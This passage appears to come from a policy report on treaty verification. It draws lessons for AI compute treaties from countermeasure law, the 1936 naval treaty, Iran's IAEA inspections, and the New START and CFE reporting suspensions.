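The International Law Commission's draft commentary (2001) sets out the conditions under which B may stop its own reports to put pressure on A. B must first call on A to comply, then announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights without this notice. B may act only against the state responsible for the breach, and it must stop once A has complied and made good any damage.

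B also acts at its own risk, because if A turns out not to have broken the treaty, B becomes the violator. This is a real danger in AI verification, where a rerun of part of a training record may fail because of a hardware fault.

A countermeasure must be proportionate, or "commensurate with the injury suffered". In one case from the 1970s, France refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted this response, even though it was somewhat harsher than the French measure, because it concerned the same routes and an important principle was at stake. The ICJ took a stricter view in a dispute over a joint dam project on the Danube. Hungary broke the agreement by abandoning the work, and Czechoslovakia responded by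 diverting the river, which deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. The Court held that the diversion was disproportionate.

The commission thinks that a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same duty as the breach or a closely related one. Withholding a chip register because A refused an inspection would fit this principle well, but training a model with 10^27 FLOP because A filed its register two months late would not.

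In a treaty with more members, B also owes its register to C and D, and A's breach doesn't excuse B from that duty. B would have to keep filing with the treaty body and ask it not to pass the register to A. B can hardly breach the cap as a countermeasure either, because it owes compliance with the cap to every party.

Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible, so that both sides can return to normal afterwards. The International Law Commission explains that this duty can't be absolute because, for example, a requirement to notify others of an activity "is of no value after the activity has been undertaken". Notice of a training run gives no warning if it arrives after the run has ended, but a chip register due in March still shows where the chips are if B files it in September. When B has a choice, it should therefore withhold declarations such as the register and keep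 sending notifications.

Some duties are immune from countermeasures, including any procedure for settling the dispute itself. The ICJ held in 1972 that a state can't disable a treaty's clauses on going to court by suspending the treaty, because those clauses may exist to test whether the suspension is valid. The commission's list of immune duties doesn't include ordinary reports, though AI reports could serve a similar purpose. If A claims that it suspended the cap because B was cheating, B's records are the obvious evidence. But if the treaty has a tribunal, both states must continue to give it whatever its procedure requires, and that could include chip records.

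B could also keep reporting and reserve its other options, but it should say so in writing. Under Article 45, a state that knows about a breach can lose the right to suspend over it if its conduct amounts to accepting that the treaty remains in operation. Filing its registers on time for two years without protest might count as such acceptance.

### Missing reports and destroyed records

Even during a valid suspension of the whole treaty, Article 72 in the FCDO text still requires the parties to "refrain from acts tending to obstruct the resumption of the operation of the treaty".

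A's failure to file its register probably doesn't breach the duty in Article 72 not to obstruct the treaty's resumption. The same article releases the parties from performing the treaty during the suspension, and that release would mean little if they still had to send all their reports. B could argue that a long silence obstructs resumption because B won't accept the cap again without knowing what A has built. This argument has some force in practice, but the wording is against it because the duty is to refrain from certain acts, not to take action such as filing a register.

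Destroying records during a suspension makes the treaty harder to resume than skipping reports does. Suppose A suspends the treaty for eighteen months and skips three registers. If A has kept its purchase, transfer and scrapping records, it can file a new register at the end, and B can reconcile it with the last one, chip by chip. If A has ordered its companies to delete those records, B must either trust A's new opening figure or ask inspectors to count everything again. The deletion order is also an act rather than an omission, and A would find it difficult to give an innocent reason for it. Removing inspectors' seals or scattering declared chips across unlisted buildings would raise the same objection.

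A state that lets its records lapse falls between these cases. Companies routinely delete old files, and a government that does nothing about it may not have committed an "act". Cost is a fair excuse for not keeping every saved copy of a large model, since the copies from a single training run can fill thousands of terabytes. It is not a fair excuse for losing a list of 400,000 chips with their serial numbers and addresses, which would fit on a phone.

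Withdrawal gives even less protection. Article 70 preserves rights and obligations that arose while the treaty was in force, so A would arguably still owe a register that was due before it left. But the treaty would not be expected to resume for A, and nothing in the convention would prevent A from deleting its own records the next day.

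## When limits lapsed and reporting continued: the 1936 naval treaty and Iran

The Second London Naval Treaty specified what would happen to the parties' reports if one of them exceeded the limits. The United States, France, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India signed it on 25 March 1936 to replace two treaties that expired that December. In 1938 the parties raised their main limit, but the reporting articles stayed in force.

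The treaty limited the size of warships but not their number. According to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, a battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons, an aircraft carrier 23,000 and a submarine 2,000. Displacement here means the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel. Battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, or up to 16 inches if another party to the 1922 Washington treaty refused the smaller size by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit became 16 inches.

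The preamble lists the exchange of information as an aim alongside limitation, which makes this treaty more like the register treaty between A and B than the verification treaty. A protocol obliged the three powers to report basic facts about new ships from January to July 1937 if the treaty took effect late. The treaty did take effect late, so for about six months they had to report to each other but had no limits. In another protocol, they expressed the hope that the reporting system would continue after the treaty expired at the end of 1942.

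### Four months' notice

Each party had to send the others its building programme in the first four months of every year, listing the number of ships of each type and their largest guns. At least four months before laying a ship's keel, which marks the start of construction, it had to send them fifteen details about the ship, including displacement, length, speed and armament. It later reported the date of the keel-laying and the finished ship's details, and every January it listed important alterations and ships it had scrapped. The recipients had to keep all this confidential until the sender published it.

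Suppose Britain sent its programme on 1 March 1939 and a battleship's particulars on 1 May. The earliest it could lay the keel would be the end of August. If its designers changed the guns on 1 July, the four-month wait would restart, and the earliest date would move to the end of October. Battleships took about four years to build at the time, so other navies had plenty of time to respond.

The treaty provided for no inspections. It did have four clauses that released a party from some of its duties:

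| Clause | Trigger | What a party could set aside | What it still had to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2) | Another state's cruiser building | The ban on new cruisers above 8,000 tons, up to 10,000 | Everything, with the usual four-month wait |
| Article 25 | An outside state authorises, builds or acquires an oversized ship | Size limits for the rest of the treaty, and the current year's programme | Each ship's particulars before the keel, with no wait |
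| Article 26 | Another change that affects national security | The current year's programme only | Each ship's particulars before the keel, with no wait |
| Article 24 | War | Any or all duties | Whatever it had not suspended |

Article 25, the main escalator clause, let a party exceed the limits after giving its reasons, consulting the others and normally waiting three months. It could then lay a ship's keel the day after sending the ship's particulars. The other navies lost four months of warning, which was a modest loss when construction took four years but would be a large one for a training run that takes weeks. The party still had to report finished ships, alterations and later years' programmes.

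### Japan's silence and the new limit

Japan walked out of the London talks in January 1936 and never joined the treaty. In June 1937 Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that Britain and Japan would therefore exchange no naval information, according to *NAVAL ARMAMENT PROGRAMMES* in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

On 5 February 1938, Britain asked Japan for information and assurances about its battleships. Britain said it would be "compelled to assume" that Japan was building or had ordered oversized ships if no satisfactory answer arrived by 20 February, according to a newspaper in Papers Past. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament that Japan had refused on 12 February and had sent similar replies to France and the United States (Hansard, 1938). Another report in Papers Past quotes Japan as seeing "no logical reasoning" in Britain's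 assumption. Japan offered to discuss limits on the quantity of arms instead.

Japan had a point, since it had no duty to report to anyone. But the suspicion was correct. Three months earlier, Japan had laid the keel of the *Yamato*, which would displace more than 60,000 tons.

The treaty powers didn't know this, which made Article 25 awkward to use. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), US Secretary of State Cordell Hull admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, but argued that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security. He thought Article 26 was the safer legal ground, although its text releases a party only from its building programme, not from the size limits.

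In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed telling the other parties that Japan's refusal left them no choice but to accept reports of oversized ships. He gave way when the others preferred Article 25. The treaty powers used the silence of Japan, which was outside the treaty, to fill a gap in the evidence, and they began the consultations that Article 25 required.

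The United States, Britain and France disagreed about what should replace the old limit. The United States wanted no limit. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* describes a meeting on 12 April at which the French feared that this would encourage other European navies to build, eventually in smaller classes of ship too. The British said that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. The British were also in a hurry, because separate agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union obliged them to announce a definite programme to both countries.

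On 30 June the three powers signed a protocol that raised the tonnage limit to 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch limit on guns. Duff Cooper told Parliament that day, according to Hansard, that the new figure was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest they could agree on. Britain told the other naval powers that it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped the Europeans would do the same. Germany also signed a similar protocol on 30 June, and the Soviet Union followed in July, according to the Timaru Herald's *NAVAL POLICY* (1938). Italy joined the main protocol in December, according to the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

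The parties first used an escape clause and later agreed to raise the limit, which affected their reporting. If the United States had exceeded the old limit under Article 25, it would not have had to wait four months before laying a keel. After the protocol, a 44,000-ton ship was within the limit, so on the natural reading the ordinary notices and the four-month wait applied to it. Britain's parallel protocol with Poland, printed in Dziennik Ustaw as *Protokół między Rzecząpospolitą Polską a Wielką Brytanią* (1938), changes only the tonnage figure in their agreement.

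### Whether the notices came, and why they stopped

The best evidence that governments sent their notices comes from Britain's July 1937 agreement with Germany, which had its own size limits and information exchange. Duff Cooper said in April 1938 that each government kept the other informed of its naval programme (Hansard). In May 1939 a junior minister told Parliament that both governments had "hitherto" carried out the exchange, and that Britain had received particulars of all the latest German ships (Hansard, 1939). This is only indirect evidence about the exchange between Britain, France and the United States, but those three had less reason to hide ships from one another.

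Germany's reports may have been complete, but they were not correct. Germany declared the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but its real displacement was about 41,700 tons, which was almost a fifth more and still under the new limit. With no inspectors to measure the ship, Britain had a precise but incorrect figure.

By the time the junior minister spoke, Germany had already formally ended the exchange of information. In WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* (1939), dated 27 April, Germany cancelled its promise to keep its fleet at 35 percent of Britain's and declared that the information articles had lapsed because they required "open confidence" between the two countries. It promised to keep observing the limits on ship size. According to Papers Past, Britain replied in June that its own forecasts of strength were also cancelled, and asked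 whether Germany still considered itself bound by the rest of the 1937 agreement.

Germany argued on the assumption that states report to each other because they trust each other. Britain had approached Japan on nearly the opposite assumption, that it most needed information from a navy it didn't trust. Britain's view seems better for arms control, but no one can make a state report by arguing how useful its reports would be.

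The war ended the obligations that remained. Britain and its dominions suspended every duty under Article 24, including the reports. France did the same in a note of 10 September, which Bullitt (1939) passed on in *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*. Hull (1939), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, explained that the United States, though neutral, suspended all its obligations on 2 October because several other parties had done so. Article 24 would have let the parties continue some of the notices, but Britain would then have had to send the particulars of every new warship, months before construction, to Italy, which was Germany's ally and now a party to the treaty.

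Britain and France gained most from the notices after 1938. They could plan their ships around what their neighbours had announced, and Britain could offer to stay at 40,000 tons because it expected to be told if others went higher. The notices made the increase in tonnage more orderly than an open race. Britain also threatened to abandon the limit unless Japan reported, but this failed completely.

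### Iran's two sets of duties

Iran's duties to the IAEA came from two sources. The first is the safeguards agreement that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, which Iran has had since 1974. The agreement requires Iran to file declarations and admit inspectors, but it does not limit how much uranium Iran may enrich, provided the material stays in peaceful use and under safeguards.

The limits came from the 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suited to power stations, and to hold no more than 202.8 kilograms of enriched uranium. The deal also added monitoring by having Iran apply the Additional Protocol and letting the agency put cameras in workshops that made centrifuge parts and track the output of uranium mills.

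President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The deal allowed Iran to respond by ceasing to perform its commitments "in whole or in part". In 2019 Iran began to drop the limits one at a time, but it left the monitoring in place. Most of the table's entries from June 2025 onwards follow the agency's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in condensed form in Persian.

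| Date | What happened | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Iran passes the stockpile limit, then the 3.67 percent limit | Everything the deal provided for; the agency confirms both breaches within days |
| November 2019 | Iran resumes enrichment at Fordow, which the deal ruled out | As before |
| January–February 2020 | Iran says it will observe no more limits on enrichment; its stock reaches 1,020.9 kg | As before |
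| January 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 20 percent | As before |
| 23 February 2021 | Iran stops the deal's extra monitoring and the Additional Protocol | Regular safeguards inspections; Iran keeps the camera recordings |
| April 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 60 percent | Regular inspections; the agency can only estimate the total stock |
| June 2022 | Iran removes 27 cameras | Regular inspections and about 40 other cameras |
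| 12–24 June 2025 | The agency's board finds Iran in non-compliance; Israel and then the United States bomb nuclear sites | The agency halts its checks and withdraws all its inspectors |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation | Nothing at first |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections | Some undamaged sites, but none of the bombed ones |
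| 20 November 2025 | Iran declares the Cairo agreement over | Still none of the bombed sites |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | The agency halts its checks again |
| September 2026 | The board refers Iran to the UN Security Council | The Bushehr power station |
| 13 November 2026 | The agency reports that it can't verify the uranium stock | Only Bushehr |

Inspectors can no longer see 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent and 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The total is nearly 45 times the 2015 limit. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms at 60 percent is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the 60 percent uranium could supply around ten.

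### The recordings Iran kept

In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law that gave the other parties about two months to ease sanctions before Iran cut back inspections. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, flew to Tehran just before the deadline and negotiated a temporary arrangement. The cameras would keep running for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings. It would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions and erase them if not.

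The arrangement lapsed in June 2021 after a one-month extension. Iran still left many cameras running, and that September it let inspectors service them and replace the memory cards. The used cards stayed in Iran, sealed by both sides so that neither could open them without the other noticing.

Under this arrangement, the agency kept a chance of reconstructing what had happened in the workshops, and Iran kept something to trade. But the recordings would be useful only if they had no gaps. In June 2021, sabotage at a workshop in Karaj destroyed a camera, and inspectors could not recover its memory card. A year later Iran removed the 27 cameras, which ended the recordings.

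Suppose the sealed cards showed 4,000 centrifuge rotors made by June 2022, and inspectors later counted 4,000 centrifuges in Iran's plants. The match would prove little, because a workshop could have made another 1,000 rotors after the cameras came down and sent them somewhere else.

### Two breaks in the record

The agency lost what it calls *continuity of knowledge*. Inspectors measure a container of uranium, seal it and leave a camera pointing at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the footage shows nothing unusual, they can rely on the old measurement. After a long enough interruption, they can't. Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?* notes that confidence in the inventory declines the longer inspectors cannot follow the material.

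After 2021 the agency lost track of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made, and of Iran's heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It later said it could not recover this information. It could still track Iran's enriched uranium because inspectors regularly visited the plants that produced it. In January 2023 they took samples at Fordow that contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, close to weapons grade.

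The agency's record of Iran's highly enriched uranium was interrupted in June 2025. Grossi wrote in November 2026 that "more than a year" had passed since the agency lost continuity of knowledge over the material, The Business Times reported. Inspectors could probably restore much of the record by finding and weighing the uranium, which is easier than establishing how many centrifuges a workshop made in a particular month. But any shortfall would be hard to interpret, because the missing uranium might be under rubble or Iran might have moved it.

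In the same report, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use. It lacked the evidence to tell, and did not find that Iran had diverted any.

Inspectors never got to check one of Iran's last declarations before the war. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day Israel began bombing. Seventeen months later the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The agency has had to rely on commercial satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but couldn't show what the vehicles carried.

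### How much the separate footing explains

Safeguards inspections may have survived because they had their own legal basis, so Iran could abandon the deal without abandoning them. This explanation fits the years from February 2021 to June 2025 well. Iran stopped most of what the deal had added but kept admitting inspectors under the 1974 agreement, and the cameras it removed in 2022 were ones it regarded as going beyond that agreement.

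Even then there was one exception, a rule in an arrangement attached to the safeguards agreement that required Iran to describe a new plant as soon as it decided to build it. Iran stopped applying the rule in February 2021, although the agency insisted that no state could drop it on its own.

That explanation does not hold for the earlier period. Between July 2019 and February 2021, Iran exceeded limit after limit while the deal's cameras and extra inspections continued, though these had no basis outside the deal. Iran kept them because it wanted others to see the breaches. It was trying to push the European governments into compensating it for American sanctions, and confirmation by inspectors made its pressure more credible. It could also present each step as measured and reversible.

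The explanation also doesn't account for what happened after June 2025. The agency has said repeatedly that Iran can't suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. According to Tabnak's version of the report, Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally unenforceable and practically impossible. Whoever is right in law, most inspections stopped even though the duty remained.

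In late 2026, a site's sensitivity explained inspectors' access better than the legal source of Iran's obligations did. Bushehr shows this most clearly, because the same agreement covers Bushehr and Fordow. The agency inspected the Bushehr power station in September and October, and in October it also prepared to verify spent fuel that Iran expects to move to a new store in 2027. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel and holds few secrets, so Iran loses little by allowing inspections there.

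The separate footing of the safeguards duties had a less direct effect. Because these duties had not ended with the deal, the board could still find Iran in breach of them and refer it to the Security Council, which it had not done for 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The board could therefore keep demanding reports, but this did not produce any.

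### Stability or leverage

The inspectors' reports probably helped delay the open attack on Iran's nuclear sites, which came nearly six years after Iran's first breach. Western governments knew from the reports roughly how much uranium Iran held at its declared plants, so diplomats could bargain over those quantities when talks on reviving the deal began in Vienna in 2021. Inspectors were still visiting Iranian sites almost every day in the months before the war.

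But the calm was only relative. Saboteurs hit the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2020 and 2021. The strikes of June 2025 began one day after the board's finding of non-compliance, when inspectors still knew where most of the uranium was. Accurate reports reduced disputes about the facts, but Iran's enemies could also learn from them how close it was getting to a bomb, and were free to act on that knowledge.

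Iran now accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action, and The Business Times observes that attacks have twice followed the agency's findings. The reports may not have caused the attacks, since both governments had their own intelligence on Iran, but the sequence gives Iran a reason to keep inspectors out of sites that might be bombed again. Iran also objected to an American offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, saying it could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi had to promise to do more to protect confidential information.

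Iran gained little by using the monitoring as leverage. It cut monitoring in February 2021 to force an end to sanctions, but the sanctions stayed. It removed the cameras in 2022 in response to a critical board resolution, and the agency's demands grew. This kind of leverage also weakens once the record has a gap that nobody can fill, because the sealed recordings are then less useful to both sides.

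The stabilising view is therefore more convincing for the first year and a half, when Iran deliberately kept its breaches visible. From 2021 it used inspectors' access mainly as a bargaining chip, and since June 2025 fear of another attack has been at least as important. In November 2026 Grossi proposed gradual technical steps towards the inspectors' return, and Iran ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances". The hidden stockpile may still strengthen Iran's position in any future talks, but it also leaves other governments to assume the worst about 440.9 kilograms of uranium, much as the naval powers did about Japan's battleships in 1938.

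## When reporting stopped and limits were said to hold: New START and the CFE Treaty

In February 2023 Russia stopped reporting to the United States on its long-range nuclear weapons under New START, a treaty the two countries signed in 2010 that took effect in February 2011. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits, but for three years after it stopped reporting, American officials had to judge without its reports whether it was keeping that promise. Iran had done the reverse in 2019, when it exceeded limits on its nuclear program but continued to report.

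### What the two countries told each other

New START set three limits for each side: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed. Satellites can provide much of the evidence needed to check the first and third limits, because silos, submarines and bombers are large and take years to build. Warheads are harder to count because one missile can carry several, hidden under its nose cone.

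The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the data the two countries exchanged. Twice a year, each side sent the other a database listing its total deployed warheads, the totals on land-based and submarine missiles, and the number at each base, and it sent notifications of changes in between. When a notification showed that a missile had gone into storage or a submarine had begun a long overhaul, the other side could lower its estimate, because those warheads no longer counted as deployed. By February 2023 the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notifications, nearly six a day, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), in the American Journal of International Law.

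Each side could also make 18 inspections a year. In up to ten of them, the host declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten such inspections would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation, by the sampling formula for training records.

### From a pandemic pause to a suspension

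The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States announced an inspection in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites under a clause that the United States said was meant for problems at particular sites. That November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission. In January 2023, the State Department declared Russia in violation of the treaty for refusing inspections and for failing to hold the commission meeting.

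Putin announced the suspension of New START on 21 February 2023, and a Russian law put it into effect on 28 February. Russia stopped sending notifications that day. Lee (2023) reported in *America and Russia have stopped sharing nuclear weapons data* that the United States offered to keep exchanging the twice-yearly data, but Russia answered that it would not send its own. The United States then withheld the database due on 30 March. In May it published its three totals, a small part of what it had withheld.

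The United States kept sending daily notifications for another two months. On 1 June it stopped those too, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and said it would provide no *telemetry*, the flight data that a missile transmits during a test. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls these steps proportionate and reversible countermeasures.

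| Duty | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The three limits | Promised to keep them | Kept them |
| Twice-yearly database | Stopped after 28 February 2023 | Withheld from 30 March 2023 |
| Notifications of status and location | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Refused from 1 June 2023 |
| Notice of missile launches | Promised to continue | Continued |

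Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said on 29 March that "all types of work under the treaty" had stopped. The launch notices could continue because a 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required them, separately from a similar duty in New START. Under the 1988 agreement, each country must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. The United States also went on giving notice of major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement.

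### Whether Russia could suspend

New START lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it has no clause on suspension (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). Russia therefore needed a ground for suspension in general treaty law, and its foreign ministry cited two.

One of Russia's grounds was material breach of New START. To meet the treaty's limits, the United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Russia said it had no way to confirm the conversions. The charge was serious because the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers in March 2023, which was the treaty's limit, and would have had 897 if all the converted ones counted.

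The other ground was a fundamental change of circumstances. Russia argued that it would never have signed without the principles in the treaty's preamble, and that the United States had abandoned them by seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine. It also complained that sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling, and that Ukraine, with American help, was attacking the bases the United States wanted to inspect.

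The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" and denied that it had broken the treaty. It said that it had shown Russia the converted launchers and bombers, that Russian inspectors had visas and could use commercial flights, and that the war did not excuse Russia from its duties.

No court has ruled on this, but the American position looks stronger. Russia had complained about the conversions for years and still agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty until 2026. The hostility it described followed its own invasion of Ukraine. Its claim that circumstances had transformed its obligations is also hard to reconcile with its promise to keep the limits, which were the main obligation.

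Because of the legal dispute, the two sides disagreed about whether Russia's promise to keep to the limits was binding. The United States held that Russia was still obliged to comply with them. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called the promise "nothing more than a gesture of goodwill", the Arms Control Association reported, so by Russia's own account it could end the promise at any time without breaking any obligation.

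### What Washington still knew

Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 540 deployed missiles and bombers, 759 launchers and bombers in all, and 1,549 warheads. The first two figures were well below their limits. The warhead count was one below its limit, so two more warheads anywhere in the country would have put Russia over.

The United States had doubts about Russia's warhead numbers before Russia suspended the treaty. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that the State Department, in its January 2023 report, judged that Russia was probably under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, but warned that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to check. Citing the same document, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that any excess earlier that year was not militarily significant.

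The next assessment found no significant activity above the limits as of 1 July 2023. It added that American confidence would "diminish over time" if Russia did not resume verification (quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*).

By January 2025 the State Department's wording was more cautious. It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but thought Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for parts of the year. It called this a serious compliance concern, but found that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security.

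Confidence therefore fell slowly, and for only one of the three numbers. Two years after Russia last supplied its database, American intelligence could apparently still rule out a large build-up, but it could no longer tell 1,540 warheads from 1,560. The State Department conceded that full reporting and inspections would not have removed all the uncertainty, although it called the missing information "uniquely valuable". Its public findings are hard to audit because the evidence is in a classified annex.

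The small doubt about warhead numbers matters because the warhead count could rise fastest. Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2023 that both countries' deployed strategic forces would roughly double if they loaded their existing missiles and bombers with as many warheads as they can carry. Neither country would have to build new silos to do this, so satellites would have no new silos to detect.

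### Expiry, and the months since

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the three limits informally for a year after New START ended if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty instead. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, describes a report that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits for another six months. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not.

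Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Since Russia no longer receives American data, it has to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the United States is doing so. Under Russia's terms, a mistaken finding that the United States had exceeded the warhead limits would be enough to end the moratorium.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant noted that, for the first time since the 1970s, Russia and the United States had no arms control treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new agreement. Some Cold War agreements on preventing accidental war were still in force, but they set no limits on arsenals. Six months after New START expired, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

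On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi promised in Shenzhen to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no numbers, provides for no exchange of data and sets no date for the dialogue to begin. By early December 2026 nothing had replaced New START's limits or its reports.

### Four years of one-sided data

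In 2023, the United States sent Russia notifications under New START for 13 weeks without getting any back. NATO countries had earlier sent Russia data under the CFE Treaty for nearly four years without Russia reciprocating.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. For example, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each have 20,000 tanks. After the Soviet Union broke up, the treaty had 30 parties, with a limit for each country and extra limits on the northern and southern edges of the area. Every December, each party sent all the others a list of its equipment by unit and site, valid as of 1 January. Inspectors then visited the sites and counted the equipment.

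Russia disliked the treaty's limits on how much equipment it could keep on its flanks, in places such as the North Caucasus. An updated treaty signed in 1999 would have relaxed these limits, but NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. In July 2007 Putin announced that Russia would suspend the original treaty, which, like New START, had no suspension clause. The suspension took effect on 12 December 2007. Russia stopped sending the treaty's detailed data and turned inspectors away.

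Russia said that it was no longer bound by the limits, a looser position than it would take in 2023, but that it had no plans for a massive build-up under the conditions of the time. This was a statement of intent, with no number that other governments could hold Russia to.

NATO countries kept sending Russia their own lists every December from 2007 to 2010, even after Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008. They also kept asking to inspect Russian sites, and Russia kept refusing. On 22 November 2011, about three weeks before the next lists were due, the United States announced that it would stop meeting some of its treaty obligations to Russia, including the data exchange. Other NATO members did the same, as did Georgia and Moldova. They offered to resume if Russia did, and the United States said it would voluntarily tell Russia about significant changes to American forces in Europe.

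The halt applied only to Russia. The other 29 parties went on exchanging data and admitting one another's inspectors, which shows that a multilateral reporting system can keep working without its most important member. But the remaining parties can't easily keep their data from that member if one of its allies receives it. Belarus, Russia's closest ally, was still a party and received the lists.

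Russia completed its withdrawal from the CFE Treaty on 7 November 2023. In response, NATO governments announced the same day that they would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary. The treaty still formally exists, but most of its parties no longer apply it.

### The Vienna Document

NATO still had Russian data after Russia's CFE reports ended in 2007, because both sides also took part in the Vienna Document, a set of military transparency commitments that European states first adopted in 1990 and have updated several times since. It covers all the members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It is politically binding, meaning that states have promised to follow it but it isn't a treaty.

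Under the Vienna Document, states exchange information every December on their units, major weapons and military budgets, but the document doesn't limit their forces. They give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops, and invite observers if there are 13,000 or more. Each state must accept up to three inspections a year, as well as some visits to check its data. The information is less detailed than the CFE lists and the visits are far fewer, so NATO lost a lot of information in 2007 even though it kept this source.

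Russia continued to take part in the Vienna Document for about fifteen years after it suspended the CFE Treaty, but the quality of its reports was questionable. It often held large exercises without advance notice, which the document allows when the troops involved aren't warned either. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their exercise Zapad, just below the number that would have required them to invite observers, while several Western governments put the true figure at many times that. By 2023 Russia had also stopped sending its annual data.

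### Whether sending data brings data back

Reporting by the other side alone didn't persuade Russia to resume its own under either treaty. NATO members kept sending Russia their CFE lists for four years after 2007, and Russia sent none in return.

Withholding data did not bring Russia back into compliance either. Russia stayed out of the CFE Treaty after 2011. The United States withheld its New START data in 2023 expressly for this purpose. In late May, days before the second round of countermeasures, Russian officials "refused to change their current course", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*, and they did not change it afterwards. Russia had suspended the CFE Treaty over the flank limits and New START over the war in Ukraine, and it cared much more about both than about the data.

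The number of parties is probably one reason NATO countries waited four years to stop reporting to Russia, while the United States waited only 13 weeks. NATO countries had to compile their lists for 28 other states anyway, so sending Russia a copy took little extra work, and Russia would still have received much of the information through the Vienna Document. New START had only two parties, so the United States compiled its data solely for Russia, and that data included the location and status of individual nuclear missiles.

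Politics had also changed. In 2008 and 2009, Western governments were still trying to repair relations with Russia and hoped to negotiate a way back into the CFE Treaty. By 2023, they were arming Ukraine against Russia. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in June 2023 that the countermeasures would keep Russia from benefiting from a treaty it refused to obey. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered. They show that a government may keep reporting unilaterally for years, but also that it may stop within months even after publicly promising to continue.

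### Why some notices outlasted the treaties

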